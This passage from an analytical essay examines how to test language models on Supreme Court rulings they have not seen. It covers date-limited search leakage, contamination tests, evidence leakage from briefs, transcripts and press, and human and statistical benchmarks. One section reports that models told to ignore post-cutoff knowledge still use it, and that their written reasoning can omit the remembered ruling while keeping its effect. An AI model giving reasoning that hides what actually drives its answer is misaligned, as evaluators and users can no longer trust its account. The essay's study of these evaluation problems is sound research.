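where φᵢ is the influence of claim i, and ℓᵢ is 1 if the claim became public only after the date limit and 0 if it did not. For example, if three claims have influences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and only the last is too recent, the rate is 20%.

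They applied this to 827 questions that resolved after the training cutoffs of all three models in the study. Without search, the rate was at most 0.6%. With date-limited search, it was 16.7% for Qwen3.5-35B, 17.0% for Kimi K2.5 and 18.5% for Claude Sonnet 4. Like the answers to these questions, a post-cutoff ruling can be absent from the training data and still be found by a search.

The study also has a legal task, though it isn't limited to post-cutoff rulings. Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-35B the case name, parties, legal question and factual background for 100 US Supreme Court cases "from recent terms". The model had to estimate the probability that the petitioner would win, as of a date between the oral argument and the decision. They scored it as 1 minus the Brier score, so higher is better.

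When the prompt stated the date limit, the model scored 0.815, with a leakage rate of 11.7%. Date-limited search nearly tripled the leakage rate, to 32.5%, but raised the score only to 0.835. When Zhang and colleagues added a system that checks the date of every claim and discards those from after the limit, the leakage rate fell to 5.9% and the score to 0.818. They conclude that precedent, statutes and earlier opinions already give the model most of what it needs, so later information adds little.

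That may be right about the search results. If the searches had regularly turned up the outcome, the score should have risen much further. The argument about memory is weaker. Zhang and colleagues point out that asking the model to review its answer for late information barely changed the score (0.813). But a model can delete a sentence about the ruling and keep the probability it got from knowing the ruling. With 100 cases, differences of 0.02 could also be due to chance.

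A second filter can make search safer. In *OracleProto*, another model reads the title, address, date and summary of each search result, without seeing the question, and blocks any result that contains information from after the date limit. Ma and colleagues found late information in only 1.37% of the remaining results. But each attempt at a question could use up to 20 results, and if the leaks were spread at random, about a quarter of the attempts that used all 20 would include at least one. El Lahib and colleagues recommend searching an archive of pages saved before the date limit, though they did not test one.

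### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

If the ruling is already in the training data, a tester can try instructing the model to act as if it were not. A typical prompt in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) gives the model a date on which its memory ends and tells it to assume it never learned anything later.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested this approach with nine models and 477 forecasting questions. About 200 of the questions had resolved before every model's training cutoff, and the rest after all of the cutoffs. They instructed the models to use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023, a date before any of the questions had resolved. If the models had followed this instruction, they should have done about equally well on both sets.

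Human forecasters found the sets similarly hard, with Brier scores of 0.232 and 0.243, but the models averaged 0.11 on the earlier questions and 0.24 on the later ones. The instruction reduced the models' gap by 48% overall, by 91% in business, and by only 33% in politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suspect that knowledge of events with heavy news coverage is harder to suppress, and major constitutional rulings get that kind of coverage.

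A model's written reasoning does not reveal whether it remembers the ruling. Li and colleagues asked the models to reason in writing under the same instruction. For models specially trained to reason, 98.8% of the explanations contained no later facts, yet their remaining gap was larger than that of the other models (0.097 against 0.067). In a test on *Chatrie*, a model could defend its answer by citing *Carpenter*, as the Court did, whether it had worked from that precedent or remembered the result.

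The exact wording of the instruction also matters, which is a bad sign for the method. Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, found that "Use only information available before May 1, 2009" produced fewer leaks than "Assume today is May 1, 2009," though both set the same limit. Putting the instruction before the question worked better than putting it after. They also trained two small models to recognize information from after a date limit, which cut leaks by about 40 percentage points. An outside tester, however, usually cannot retrain a commercial model this way.

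A model that suppresses the event may still use its consequences. *ViAdminShift* cites a 2025 study by Gao and colleagues in which date instructions suppressed knowledge causally related to a later event in only about 19% of cases. For example, a model might leave out *Chatrie* but still use the fact that the Court threw out two geofence decisions the next day because of it.

### Why comparing scores before and after the cutoff is not enough

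Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that the usual check for contamination, comparing scores from before and after the cutoff, cannot separate memorized outcomes from fresher but legitimate knowledge. A model with a January 2026 cutoff has recent information about the law and the Justices for a case from December 2025, but that information is about five months old for a case from June 2026. The model may therefore do better on the December case even if its training data contain neither ruling.

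To show how misleading the comparison can be, they tested five leading models only on questions that had resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so no model could have memorized an answer. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier half of the questions than on the later half, with differences of up to 0.061 on a scale based on the Brier score. An auditor who did not know the cutoffs would have suspected contamination.

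Their theorem explains why more data would not help. Let m be the model's observed average error on questions from before its cutoff, and m₀ the error that it would have made without memorized outcomes. The inflation of its performance is

B = m₀ − m

The tester knows m but not m₀. Without further information, m₀ could be anything from m (if memory did not help) to 1 (the largest possible Brier score). So if a model's Brier score on pre-cutoff rulings is 0.15, the inflation could be from 0 to 0.85. Testing more rulings would make the 0.15 more precise but would not narrow that range.

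This weakens one of Li and colleagues' checks. They gave the same questions from late 2024 to DeepSeek-V3.2, which had training data from that period, and to GPT-5.1, whose cutoff was September 2024. DeepSeek had the better Brier score, 0.136 against 0.204. Memorized outcomes or more recent background knowledge could explain the difference. Their main finding still holds, because the instruction ruled out everything from after January 1, 2023, including background knowledge.

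### How much a partial memory is worth

Zhang and Stadie also give a formula for the effect of a leak on a single question. They assume that leaked information pulls the forecast some fraction w of the way toward the true outcome. If p is the honest forecast and o is the outcome (1 or 0), the new forecast is

(1 − w)p + wo

At w = 0 the leak has no effect, and at w = 1 the model in effect knows the answer. The distance between forecast and outcome shrinks by a factor of 1 − w, so the squared error shrinks by (1 − w)². The reduction in error is therefore

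inflation = honest Brier error × w(2 − w)

Suppose a model would give reversal a probability of 0.6 without a leak, and the Court reversed. The error without a leak is (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. With w = 0.5, the forecast moves halfway to 1, reaching 0.8, and the error falls to 0.04. The inflation is 0.12, or three quarters of the original error. Even w = 0.3 removes 51%. This can happen even if the model can't recall the opinion. It may have learned only a later article's remark about how police now handle location data.

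Leaks also reduce the error most when a ruling is surprising. If the honest forecast had been 0.2 and the Court reversed, the same w = 0.5 would have reduced the error by 0.48. With an honest forecast of 0.9, the reduction would have been less than 0.01. In a case like *Chatrie*, where press reports had pointed the other way, a correct prediction would especially impress a tester, but a leak would also help more than usual.

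Zhang and Stadie tested the formula by planting leaks. They trained two copies of a model on the same 95 million tokens, except that one copy's documents stated the outcomes of forecasting questions and the other's omitted them. One document per question improved the Brier score by about 0.01, 16 by about 0.04, and 64 by about 0.063. With 64 documents, the improvement ranged from 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions to 0.128 on the hardest. The formula predicted an even larger improvement on the hardest fifth, so it can overstate the effect of leaks there. A major Supreme Court ruling can easily appear in more than 64 documents.

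### The jump test and the clean comparison model

Measuring the inflation requires information from outside the scores. Zhang and Stadie propose two sources, a known cutoff and a second model.

If the model's training cutoff is known, the tester can look for a jump in error at that date. Legitimate knowledge goes stale gradually, whereas memorized outcomes stop at the cutoff. If a model's error is 0.15 just before the cutoff and 0.22 just after it, the jump of 0.07 is the sign of a leak. Kapoor and colleagues described this kind of sudden drop in performance. Comparing averages over long periods on each side of the cutoff is unreliable. Zhang and Stadie found a jump of 0.078 for GPT-5.5 at its December 2025 cutoff, using 60 questions on one side and 339 on the other. A jump measures the leak only near the cutoff and may be a poor guide to leakage on older questions.

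The other remedy is a comparison model that has seen none of the outcomes. Its error also changes between the earlier and later questions, but memory of the outcomes cannot be the reason. If the tested model's error rises by 0.08 and the comparison model's by 0.05, the 0.03 difference is the estimated inflation from memory. This works only if the two models' legitimate knowledge becomes outdated at about the same rate. Zhang and Stadie's estimate for one model was not significantly above zero with a well-matched comparison model, GPT-5, but rose to 0.055 when they used the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo instead.

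### Whether a court decides enough cases

Zhang and Stadie had 1,646 questions, and their tests could still miss effects smaller than about 0.05 to 0.11. The Supreme Court issued 56 signed decisions in OT2025. Suppose that a model's cutoff split them evenly and that the squared error varied from case to case with a standard deviation of 0.2 (an assumed but plausible figure). Zhang and Stadie put the smallest effect that a test can reliably detect at 2.8 standard errors, which here is

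2.8 × 0.2 × √(1/28 + 1/28) ≈ 0.15

That is more than twice the effect of their largest planted leak. To detect an effect of 0.05, the tester would need about 250 rulings on each side of the cutoff, or roughly nine terms of decisions in total. Counting only constitutional rulings would require even more terms.

The Court's calendar makes the jump test harder. For a model with a June 2026 cutoff, the next 90 days fall almost entirely in the Court's summer recess, so there would be few or no argued decisions to compare. A January cutoff has rulings before and after it, but more of the divisive ones come after. To get enough cases, the tester would have to include rulings from months away, and the later ones could be harder to predict for reasons unrelated to memory.

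Using a comparison model controls better for when cases were decided, because both models answer the same cases and much of the difference in difficulty cancels out. But the comparison model has to be old enough to have been trained before the rulings, and older models are usually weaker, which can make the estimated leak too large. Adding a comparison model also doesn't increase the sample from 56 decisions to several hundred.

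One term of rulings is therefore too little for either remedy, except perhaps to catch a very large leak. It is more practical to locate the cutoff with more plentiful material and save the rulings for the test. The tester can ask a model hundreds of dated news questions, as Pęzik and colleagues did, and find the last date at which its knowledge drops. Rulings issued well after both that date and the stated cutoff are then reasonable test items, provided the model cannot search the live web.

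## What briefs, oral argument and commentary give away

A model that has never seen a ruling may still have read most of what pointed to it, from lower-court opinions to journalists' guesses about the result. Access to such material is called evidence leakage. It is harder to deal with than a leak of the ruling itself, because a good lawyer would use much of the same material and because some of it suggests the wrong result.

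### Clues in the prompt and clues in the model

The tester controls only the prompt, so leaving out the argument transcript does not hide it from a model trained after the argument. For *Chatrie*, the geofence case, two of Anthropic's models differ in this way:

| Material | Public since | Could Claude Fable 5 have read it? (January 2026 cutoff) | Could Claude Fable 5.2 have read it? (June 2026 cutoff) |
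|---|---|---|---|
| Trial court's opinion | 2022 | Yes | Yes |
| Fourth Circuit's decisions | 2024 and 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| Petition for review | July 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| Main briefs | Early 2026 | Unlikely | Yes |
| Argument transcript and press reports | April 2026 | No | Yes |
| Ruling | June 29, 2026 | No | Only if the data run to the end of the month |

Suppose a tester gives Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.2 the same prompt, with only the facts and the legal question. Claude Fable 5 can use whatever it learned in training about the lower-court decisions and the petition. Claude Fable 5.2 may also have learned the Justices' questions at oral argument and weeks of commentary on them, which makes the test easier for it. To compare the models fairly, the tester can put the argument transcript in both prompts. This removes most of the newer model's advantage but also makes the test easier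 for both.

### Facts, lower-court opinions and briefs

An item with only the facts and the legal question reveals the least about the outcome, though a model that knows the precedents can still infer a lot from it. In *Carpenter*, the 2018 case on phone-company records, the Court protected data that located a phone within an area of one-eighth to four square miles. Google's records in *Chatrie* were accurate to about 20 meters, as the U.S. Supreme Court noted, which suggests that they should get at least as much protection. But the police in *Chatrie* had obtained only a few hours of data, compared with seven days in *Carpenter*. Dorf on Law's *Breaking Down Chatrie v. US, the Supreme Court’s Landmark Fourth Amendment Decision* (2026) lists that difference as one of the two big questions in the case. A constitutional test is supposed to measure how a model weighs such facts against each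 other.

Lower-court opinions also show which side lost, which is enough to apply the always-reverse baseline. A dissent in the lower court can contain the argument that the Supreme Court later adopts, so a model may get credit under a reasoning key for repeating it. How much the opinions reveal about the outcome varies. In *Chatrie* they were a poor guide to the constitutional question, since the Fourth Circuit had split 7–7 on whether there was a search, and the Fifth Circuit had ruled in a separate case that the Fourth Amendment forbids geofence warrants altogether.

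Each side's brief proposes a rule and attacks the other's, so a model given both briefs can often choose between two or three candidate holdings instead of working one out. In *Chatrie*, the government argued that obtaining a short period of location data does not count as a search and that users give up their privacy by sharing the data with Google. The majority opinion answered both arguments. A model given the briefs could have predicted that the Court would address them without being able to predict how it would rule.

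The list of each side's supporters is a different kind of clue because it contains no legal argument. Stateline's *U.S. Supreme Court weighs how far police investigations can go* (2026) reported that 31 states and the District of Columbia backed the government in *Chatrie*. The government lost, so a model that predicted the winner from this support would have been wrong.

A model can guess many of the issues that come up at oral argument, so withholding the transcript does not hide them. In *AI-Assisted Moot Courts*, Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) gave models the facts, the legal question and a lawyer's opening statement from Supreme Court arguments held in 2024, and had them write the Justices' questions. In a sample of 30 stretches of argument, the models' questions covered a large share of the legal issues that the Justices had raised. The models wrote questions for all nine Justices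 three times over, which gave them many chances to match those issues. Some models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, also came out after the arguments and may have been trained on the transcripts. Even if the finding holds for unseen cases, a model without the transcript would still not know which Justice pressed which side, or how hard.

### What oral argument adds

Justices tend to ask more questions of the side they doubt. Chief Justice John Roberts studied 28 cases and found that the side with more questions lost 86% of the time. That figure does not measure how much oral argument improves prediction, because some of those cases may have been just as easy to predict from the briefs.

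Stiglitz (2026), in *The Predictable Court*, measured the difference that oral argument data makes by training two versions of a model, one with the data and one without (an ablation study). He fine-tuned (further trained) Llama 3.1 70B, an open model that Meta released in July 2024, to predict the Justices' votes. The training cases came from the Court's 2010 to 2023 terms, and the test cases were the 56 decisions of the 2024 term, which began in October 2024.

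Other language models first turned the lower-court opinion, the briefs and the transcript into a structured summary for the fine-tuned model. The summary included the issue area, the legal stakes, how often each Justice questioned each side, whether the questions were friendly or hostile, and who interrupted when. The fine-tuned model used this summary, not the case files themselves, to estimate the probability that each Justice would vote to reverse. Stiglitz then simulated the nine votes 10,000 times, allowing for Justices' tendency to vote together. The forecast for the case was the share of simulations in which a majority voted to reverse.

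| OT2024 | Always reverse | Without argument data | With argument data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases right, of 56 | 41 (73%) | 40 (71%) | 46 (82%) |
| Reversals right, of 41 | 41 | 37 | 39 |
| Affirmances right, of 15 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Individual votes right | 65% | 70% | 74% |

(The counts follow from the rates that Stiglitz reports.)

Without argument data, the model beat a rule that always predicts reversal on individual votes, so it had learned something from the briefs and opinions, but it got one fewer case right than the rule did. With argument data, it got six more cases right, four of them affirmances. It correctly predicted 61% of votes to affirm, up from 30%, and 81% of votes to reverse, down from 91%. The argument data therefore helped mostly by correcting the model's default prediction of reversal when it was wrong.

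With argument data, the model's probabilities also had a lower Brier score for cases, 0.16, than a constant forecast would have had. Giving every case a 66% chance of reversal, roughly the historical rate, would have scored 0.20.

Six cases are weak evidence for a general conclusion. If the argument data corrected six predictions and spoiled none, a result this one-sided would occur by chance about 3% of the time. If they corrected eight and spoiled two, it would occur about 11% of the time. The totals fit either possibility. Stiglitz warns that one term gives noisy estimates. The two versions also differed slightly in training, because the one without argument data was trained for one fewer pass through the cases.

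The gains varied widely between Justices. Accuracy rose by ten percentage points or more for Sonia Sotomayor, Ketanji Brown Jackson and Neil Gorsuch. Without argument data, the model got only about 55% of Gorsuch's votes right. For Brett Kavanaugh, Amy Coney Barrett, Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, the argument added almost nothing or made predictions slightly worse. The three commercial products that predicted *Chatrie* also had the transcript, and the only votes they got wrong were Kavanaugh's and Barrett's. Those errors fit Stiglitz's results, though one case is weak evidence.

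Argument data helped most in criminal procedure, First Amendment, due process and union cases, but did not help in economic, civil rights and tax cases. A constitutional test draws heavily on the first three areas, so the transcript may matter more for such a test than for the Court's cases as a whole. But OT2024 had only ten criminal procedure cases, four First Amendment cases and three due process cases. Criminal procedure also remained the hardest area, and the model got only six of the ten cases right even with argument data.

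### Whether the case summaries contained the outcome

Llama 3.1 cannot have been trained on the OT2024 rulings, because Meta released it before the term began. But the models that wrote the summaries may have been. Stiglitz calls them "frontier LLMs" and doesn't give their names or cutoffs. His article is dated April 2026, and the Court had finished OT2024 by the summer of 2025. A model with an August 2025 cutoff, for example, could have been trained on every opinion of the term. Its description of a case's legal stakes might have made the winning side's position sound stronger without mentioning the ruling.

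Both versions in the ablation relied on summaries of the same briefs and lower-court opinions. Those summaries probably did not give away many outcomes, because the version without argument data did not beat the always-reverse baseline. The argument data could still have leaked outcomes. Hindsight is unlikely to affect a count of questions much, but it could affect a judgment about whether a question was hostile.

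Hindsight could also have lowered the score. The models that wrote the summaries were probably trained on text about most of the older cases in the fine-tuning set. If they slanted those summaries toward the winner, the fine-tuned model would have learned to rely on the slant, and it would have done worse on OT2024 if the OT2024 summaries had no slant. Someone could settle this by redoing the summaries with a model released before October 2024. Stiglitz is also posting predictions for OT2025 cases before the Court decides them, which avoids the problem for those cases.

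### Press reports, crowds and markets

An oral argument transcript contains signs of how the Justices lean, but a reader has to interpret them. In press and expert commentary, someone has already interpreted them, so a model can repeat the conclusion without understanding the case.

One of Feldman's three examples from October Term 2025 is *Trump v. Barbara*, the dispute over President Trump's attempt to restrict birthright citizenship. A Washington Post analysis rated the administration's chances as extremely low before the argument. CBS News reported after the argument that the Court appeared skeptical, and the administration lost. A model that had read either report could have predicted the loss without any view on what the Fourteenth Amendment means. The reports were less helpful for predicting the votes, which crossed ideological lines.

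The Court heard *Louisiana v. Callais*, a redistricting case, twice. After the second argument, Fox News reported that the conservative majority seemed ready to weaken the Voting Rights Act significantly. The ruling went in that direction, so a model that had seen the commentary could have predicted the winner. It could have predicted much less of the holding, because the ruling's scope and legal structure were harder to foresee.

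Reports on the oral argument in *Chatrie*, by contrast, would have misled a model that relied on them. The Justices "seemed inclined" to allow geofence warrants, according to Associated Press' *Supreme Court seems inclined to allow police to use geofence warrants* (2026), and Stateline reported the same impression. Orin Kerr, a law professor who followed the argument live, wrote that afternoon in *A Few Thoughts on the Chatrie Oral Argument* (2026) that it was "a good morning for the government" overall. CyberScoop's *Supreme Court justices skeptically question both sides in geofence surveillance case* (2026), however, described sharp questions for both lawyers. On balance, these reports suggested that the government would win, but Chatrie won 6–3. Bonk (2026), in *The US Supreme Court restricts use of geofence warrants*, described the result as a surprise.

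Sotomayor voted for Chatrie, but one of her remarks could easily have led a reader to predict a vote for the government. Associated Press quoted her as saying that the warrant was not a general one because it identified "a place, a crime, a timeframe." She was answering only one of Chatrie's arguments, and she joined Jackson's separate opinion criticizing the later steps of the warrant.

The press predicted the wrong winner but was closer on the future of geofence warrants. The Associated Press had suggested that the Court might avoid deciding whether there was a search and simply rule that police can use such warrants. The Court instead decided only that there was a search, but as the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court finds geofence warrants constitute a search under Fourth Amendment* noted, it did not declare the tactic unconstitutional. The press reports would have been a good guide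 to a test question about whether police could still seek geofence warrants after the ruling.

Feldman chose these cases as illustrations, so they do not show how often the press is right, but they suggest that some rulings are better test items than others. A model that gets *Barbara* right may have repeated the commentary. That is an unlikely explanation for a correct answer on *Chatrie*, though the model may just have guessed that the Court would reverse.

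Forecasting contests and betting markets condense commentary into a number. Players of FantasySCOTUS, an online contest, predicted 76% of OT2024 cases correctly, and they could read the press and wait until shortly before the decision to make their predictions. On Polymarket, a betting site, traders buy and sell contracts on future events, and a contract's price works as a probability. In *WORLDREASONER*, Chi, Chamoun and colleagues (2026) compared Polymarket prices with timelines of the events behind 81 general news questions. For 75% of the questions, the price moved in the direction that the events as a whole pointed. They note that markets often react before the date of an event.

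Showing a model a prediction-market price undermines a test of legal reasoning more than showing it a brief, because the price contains no legal argument and the model can copy it straight into its answer. The model's Brier score would then measure the accuracy of the traders' forecasts.

### The *Dobbs* draft

On May 2, 2022, Politico published a draft of the majority opinion in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, a case about Mississippi's ban on most abortions after 15 weeks of pregnancy. In the draft, Justice Alito overruled *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 decision that established a constitutional right to abortion. The Court confirmed the next day that the draft was authentic but said it was not final. It issued the ruling on June 24, with most of the draft's reasoning intact.

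A model whose training data ended in early June 2022 would pass the usual checks, because the ruling came after its cutoff and it could not give the date of the ruling or describe what the dissenters wrote. But its training data could have included detailed accounts of the holding and the reasons for it, which would make an answer key based on either useless.

After the draft opinion in *Dobbs* leaked in May 2022, forecasters could still try to predict the votes, because a Justice could have changed sides before the decision. Politico had reported that four other Justices were with Alito and that Roberts's position was unclear. Roberts eventually voted to uphold Mississippi's law but not to overrule *Roe*. *Dobbs* therefore remained usable as an easy question about votes, but it could no longer test whether a model could work out the constitutional argument for itself, because the draft contained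 that argument. Such leaks are very rare, and a tester can drop the case.

### Whether an early clue counts as a leak

Researchers differ on what counts as a leak. El Lahib and colleagues, who tested date-limited searches, counted only information from after the date limit. By that standard, everything published before a ruling is fair to use, including the *Dobbs* draft. Stiglitz, who is stricter, allows the briefs and the transcript but excludes commentary, because he wants to know whether a machine can understand the case rather than what people say about it. He also excludes the date of the decision as a possible leak, since a divided Court may take longer to rule. Asking about a pending case in mid-June can give a similar clue, because it shows that the Justices did not settle the case quickly.

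Stiglitz also keeps cases from the test term out of the training data, because cases in one term can share influences such as the mood among the Justices or their relations with the president. The same concern applies to a commercial model whose cutoff falls in the middle of a term. Its training data includes some of the term's rulings, which may help it predict the rest.

The right standard depends on what the tester wants to know. A lawyer advising a client on a pending case should use the transcript, the commentary and the betting odds, and a forecasting model that ignored them would do its job poorly. A test of independent legal reasoning measures whether the model can reach an answer from the constitution, the precedents and the facts, so a report that the Justices seemed skeptical would give the model a hint.

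Legal theorists had a similar disagreement earlier. Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court Justice, wrote in 1897 that by law he meant "the prophecies of what the courts will do in fact." On this view, a model's ability to predict rulings from the Justices' tone of voice counts as knowledge of the law. The philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that people also use rules to guide their own conduct, which is different from predicting what a judge will do. Someone drafting a city ordinance needs the kind of knowledge Hart had in mind, because there is usually no pending case with a transcript to read.

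Banning all material from before the ruling would be too strict. Judges read the briefs and listen to the argument before they decide, and few people think this makes their reasoning less independent. A model without the briefs might fail because it did not know an important fact or precedent, and that failure would be weak evidence about its reasoning.

A tester can sort clues by whether they would still matter if nine other judges were deciding the case. The argument that phone users do not really choose to share their location with Google would matter to any judge, but the number of hostile questions from Gorsuch would not. A transcript contains both kinds, since a Justice's hypothetical can expose a weakness in a lawyer's position and also reveal how that Justice leans. To keep only the substance, a tester could remove the Justices' names and rewrite their questions as neutral objections.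 The number of objections to each side would still be a clue, so the tester would have to even that out too.

Whether the transcript counts as a hint can change the result. Stiglitz's model beat the always-reverse baseline by five cases with the transcript, but did one case worse than the baseline without it. If the transcript is a hint, the lower score is the relevant one. But that score doesn't estimate how well a current model would reason from full briefs, because Stiglitz trained his model to predict votes from summaries, and it never had to construct a legal argument.

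### Dropping every case that was open before the cutoff

Chi and colleagues exclude a question for a given model if the question was open before that model's cutoff, even if the answer came later, because the training data may contain clues to the outcome. They do let models search for evidence from before a simulated date, but there they control exactly which articles the model can see.

Without search, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which has an August 2025 cutoff, answered 69.2% of 120 questions correctly, but only 52.7% of the 55 that remained after the filter removed 65. This implies that it got about 83% of the removed questions right. Memory of outcomes probably explains part of the gap, because some of the removed questions had also been resolved before the cutoff. Early clues, fresher background knowledge or easier questions could explain the rest, and the filter cannot separate these causes.

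For a court case, the filter's effect depends on when the question opened. Chatrie had been challenging the warrant since 2019, according to Techdirt's *SCOTUS Hands Down Limited 4th Amendment Win In Geofence Warrant Case* (2026). If the question opened then, no current model qualifies for the test. If it opened with the trial court's ruling in 2022, only models about as old as GPT-3.5 Turbo, which has a stated cutoff of September 2021, would qualify.

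A more lenient tester could use the date of the petition to the Supreme Court, July 28, 2025. Claude Sonnet 4, with a January 2025 cutoff, would then pass. GPT-5.4 would fail by days or weeks, and Claude Fable 5 by about half a year. Claude Fable 5 would pass only if the tester used the date of the oral argument, in April 2026, and even then its training data could include the opinions of both lower courts.

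The Court's timetable makes this a problem for nearly every case. The Court hears its last arguments of the term in April and normally accepts a case at least three months before argument, so by the end of January 2026 it had accepted almost all the cases it would decide in OT2025. The petitions had been filed even earlier. For a model with a January 2026 cutoff, a filter based on petition dates would therefore remove practically all of the term's 56 signed decisions. It would keep only cases with petitions filed from February 2026 onward. The Court would not normally hear those cases before October 2026, and most of the rulings would come in 2027, when the model's training data would be at least a year out of date.

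A few disputes are decided faster. Trump signed the order on birthright citizenship on January 20, 2025, and the Court ruled on it in *Barbara* within about a year and a half. The case would pass even the strictest filter for a model with a 2024 cutoff, because neither the order nor any lawsuit against it existed yet. But people have disputed the meaning of the Fourteenth Amendment's citizenship clause since the nineteenth century, and the model's training data would include plenty about that debate. The cases that pass the filter would also overrepresent disputes over presidential orders and include few ordinary criminal appeals like Chatrie's.

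### Scoring one case at several levels of information

A tester can ask about the same case several times, with more information each time, instead of deciding which clues are fair. Chi and colleagues did this with news questions. They ran three models at several dates between a question's opening and its answer, with searches limited to articles from before each date. Accuracy rose from about 62–65% in the first third of the period to 77–80% on the day before the answer. It reached about 86–94% with live web access, where a model could find the outcome itself.

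For *Chatrie*, the first prompt would contain the facts and the legal question, but not who won in the lower courts. The second would add the lower-court opinions, the third the briefs, the fourth the transcript and the fifth the press reports. Each prompt would go to a fresh session so that the model could not build on its earlier answers. The wording of the question and the answer key would have to stay the same in all five prompts, so the question could be "Did the police conduct a search?" but not "Will the Court reverse?", which makes little sense until the prompt includes the lower court's decision.

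The tester can then report the level at which the model starts answering correctly. A model that concludes from the facts and *Carpenter* alone that there was a search has done much of the legal work itself. A model that reaches this conclusion only after reading the transcript may have found a decisive argument in it, or may have inferred which way the Justices were leaning. Replacing the transcript with the neutral list of objections would help distinguish the two. The second level includes the lower-court opinions, which reveal who lost. If a model predicts more outcomes correctly at that level, the tester has to check whether it has simply started to predict reversals.

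*Chatrie* is especially useful at the last level, where the model reads press reports, because most of them pointed to the wrong winner. If a model gives a 70% chance that the Court will find a search after reading the briefs, but 40% after reading the reports, it has deferred to other people's guesses over its own analysis. In *Barbara*, where the reports were right, deferring to them would have improved its score.

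Scoring at several levels takes more work and does not add cases. A gap between two levels is easier to detect than a gap between two sets of cases, because the cases, and so their difficulty, are the same at both levels. But Stiglitz found a difference of only six cases over a full term, and a set limited to constitutional rulings would be smaller. Probabilities help because they can show a shift even when the predicted winner stays the same.

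The method also fails if the model was trained on the material the tester is trying to withhold. A model trained on the transcript may do as well without it in the prompt as with it, and the tester could wrongly conclude that the model did not need it. For *Chatrie*, a model with a cutoff before April 2026 can be used to measure the effect of the argument. Measuring the effect of the Fourth Circuit's opinions requires a model with a cutoff before July 2024, when the panel ruled, and such a model would be much weaker than those in use now.

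## What models have scored on rulings they had not seen

Researchers predicted Supreme Court rulings long before language models existed. Two of their statistical models still serve as benchmarks, and neither takes legal arguments as input.

### Statistical models and legal experts

In 2002, two political scientists and two legal academics set out to forecast the outcome of every case the Court would hear in its 2002–3 term (Epstein 2004, *Forecasting Supreme Court Decisions*). One set of forecasts came from a statistical model, and the other came from 71 law professors and 12 appellate lawyers, who predicted only cases in their own fields and answered before oral argument.

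The model used six facts about each case: the court it came from, the area of law, the type of petitioner, the type of respondent, whether the lower court's decision leaned liberal or conservative, and whether the petitioner raised a constitutional claim. According to Stiglitz, the model got 75% of the cases right and the experts got 59%. Taking a vote among the experts on each case raised their score to 66%.

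The model and the experts did about equally well on individual votes, at 67–68%. Ruger and colleagues report in *The Supreme Court Forecasting Project* that much of the model's lead on case outcomes came from predicting the votes of Sandra Day O'Connor and Anthony Kennedy, the moderates at the center of the Court. The experts did best on the more ideological Justices. The model had no information about the precedents, yet it predicted more case outcomes correctly than the experts did, so a correct prediction is weak evidence of legal reasoning.

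The model probably also beat the baseline of always predicting reversal. *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, 2016) reports that the Court reversed in 63% of cases over the 35 terms before the study. That rate changes from term to term, so the comparison is approximate.

Katz and colleagues built a random forest, a model that trains many decision trees on different random parts of the data and averages their predictions. Its inputs include the issue, the lower court and how often each Justice had voted to reverse. They tested it on 28,000 past cases from 1816 to 2015, training the model for each term only on earlier terms. It predicted 70.2% of case outcomes and 71.9% of Justices' votes correctly.

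Always predicting reversal would have worked poorly over those two centuries, because the Court let the lower court's judgment stand in about 60% of cases. Katz and colleagues therefore used a tougher baseline, which predicts whichever outcome was more common in the previous ten years. It scored 67.5%, less than three percentage points below the model, although the researchers chose the ten-year window in hindsight because it was nearly the best for the baseline. The model also did worse relative to the always-reverse baseline after John Roberts became Chief Justice in 2005, so its long-run average is a poor guide to how well it predicts the present Court.

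### Human forecasters and the 2024 term

The usual human benchmark is FantasySCOTUS, an online contest in which players predict each Justice's vote before the ruling. *Crowdsourcing accurately and robustly predicts Supreme Court decisions* (2017) reports that more than 7,000 people made over 600,000 predictions between 2011 and 2017, and that the best way of combining them was more than 80% accurate. The crowd got 83% of cases right in October Term 2023 and 76% in October Term 2024, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Congratulations To Kirill Muzyka, Chief Justice of FantasySCOTUS for OT 2024*.

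Methods are easiest to compare on OT2024 because Stiglitz also reran both older statistical models on that term. He had to simplify the six-fact model slightly and retrain it on cases since 2010.

| Forecaster, OT2024 | Cases right | Votes right |
|---|---|---|
| Always reverse | 73% | 65% |
| Six-fact model | 72% | 68% |
| Random forest, using only what was known at argument | 73% | 68% |
| Random forest, all inputs | 75% | 68% |
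| FantasySCOTUS crowd | 76% | 81% |
| Stiglitz's fine-tuned language model | 82% | 74% |

The first five forecasters scored within about two cases of each other. The random forest beat the always-reverse baseline by one case, and only when it could use information from after the argument, such as how long the Court took to decide.

The crowd correctly predicted 42 of 55 cases (76%), about two more than the baseline, but it beat the baseline by 16 points on individual votes. It evidently knew a lot about individual Justices, but this helped only a little in predicting who would win in a term when the Court reversed so often.

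Kirill Muzyka, a political science student with no formal training in US law, won the contest with 4,840 of 4,950 points by correctly predicting 484 of 495 votes. His result shows that a careful observer can predict far more votes than any of the models in the table, although the best of many players is bound to have had some luck, and players can wait until shortly before a ruling to predict it. Muzyka told The Volokh Conspiracy that he relies mainly on oral argument, especially friendly questions, because Justices rarely help the side they oppose.

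He also found high-profile constitutional cases easier to predict than technical disputes about statutes, because the Justices often seem to have firm views on them already. Similarly, Stiglitz's model correctly predicted 90% of the cases decided in June, when the Court tends to issue its most divisive rulings. A model might therefore score better on constitutional cases than on the whole docket just by relying on the Justices' existing views.

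### Language models on the 2023 term

*Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism* (Kieffaber, 2026) describes a trial in which Adam Unikowsky, a lawyer at Jenner & Block, asked ChatGPT and Claude to decide the seventy or so questions that the Court had faced in one term. The chatbots gave many of the same answers as the Court, but this result is hard to interpret without a count, since always predicting reversal also gives many of the right answers.

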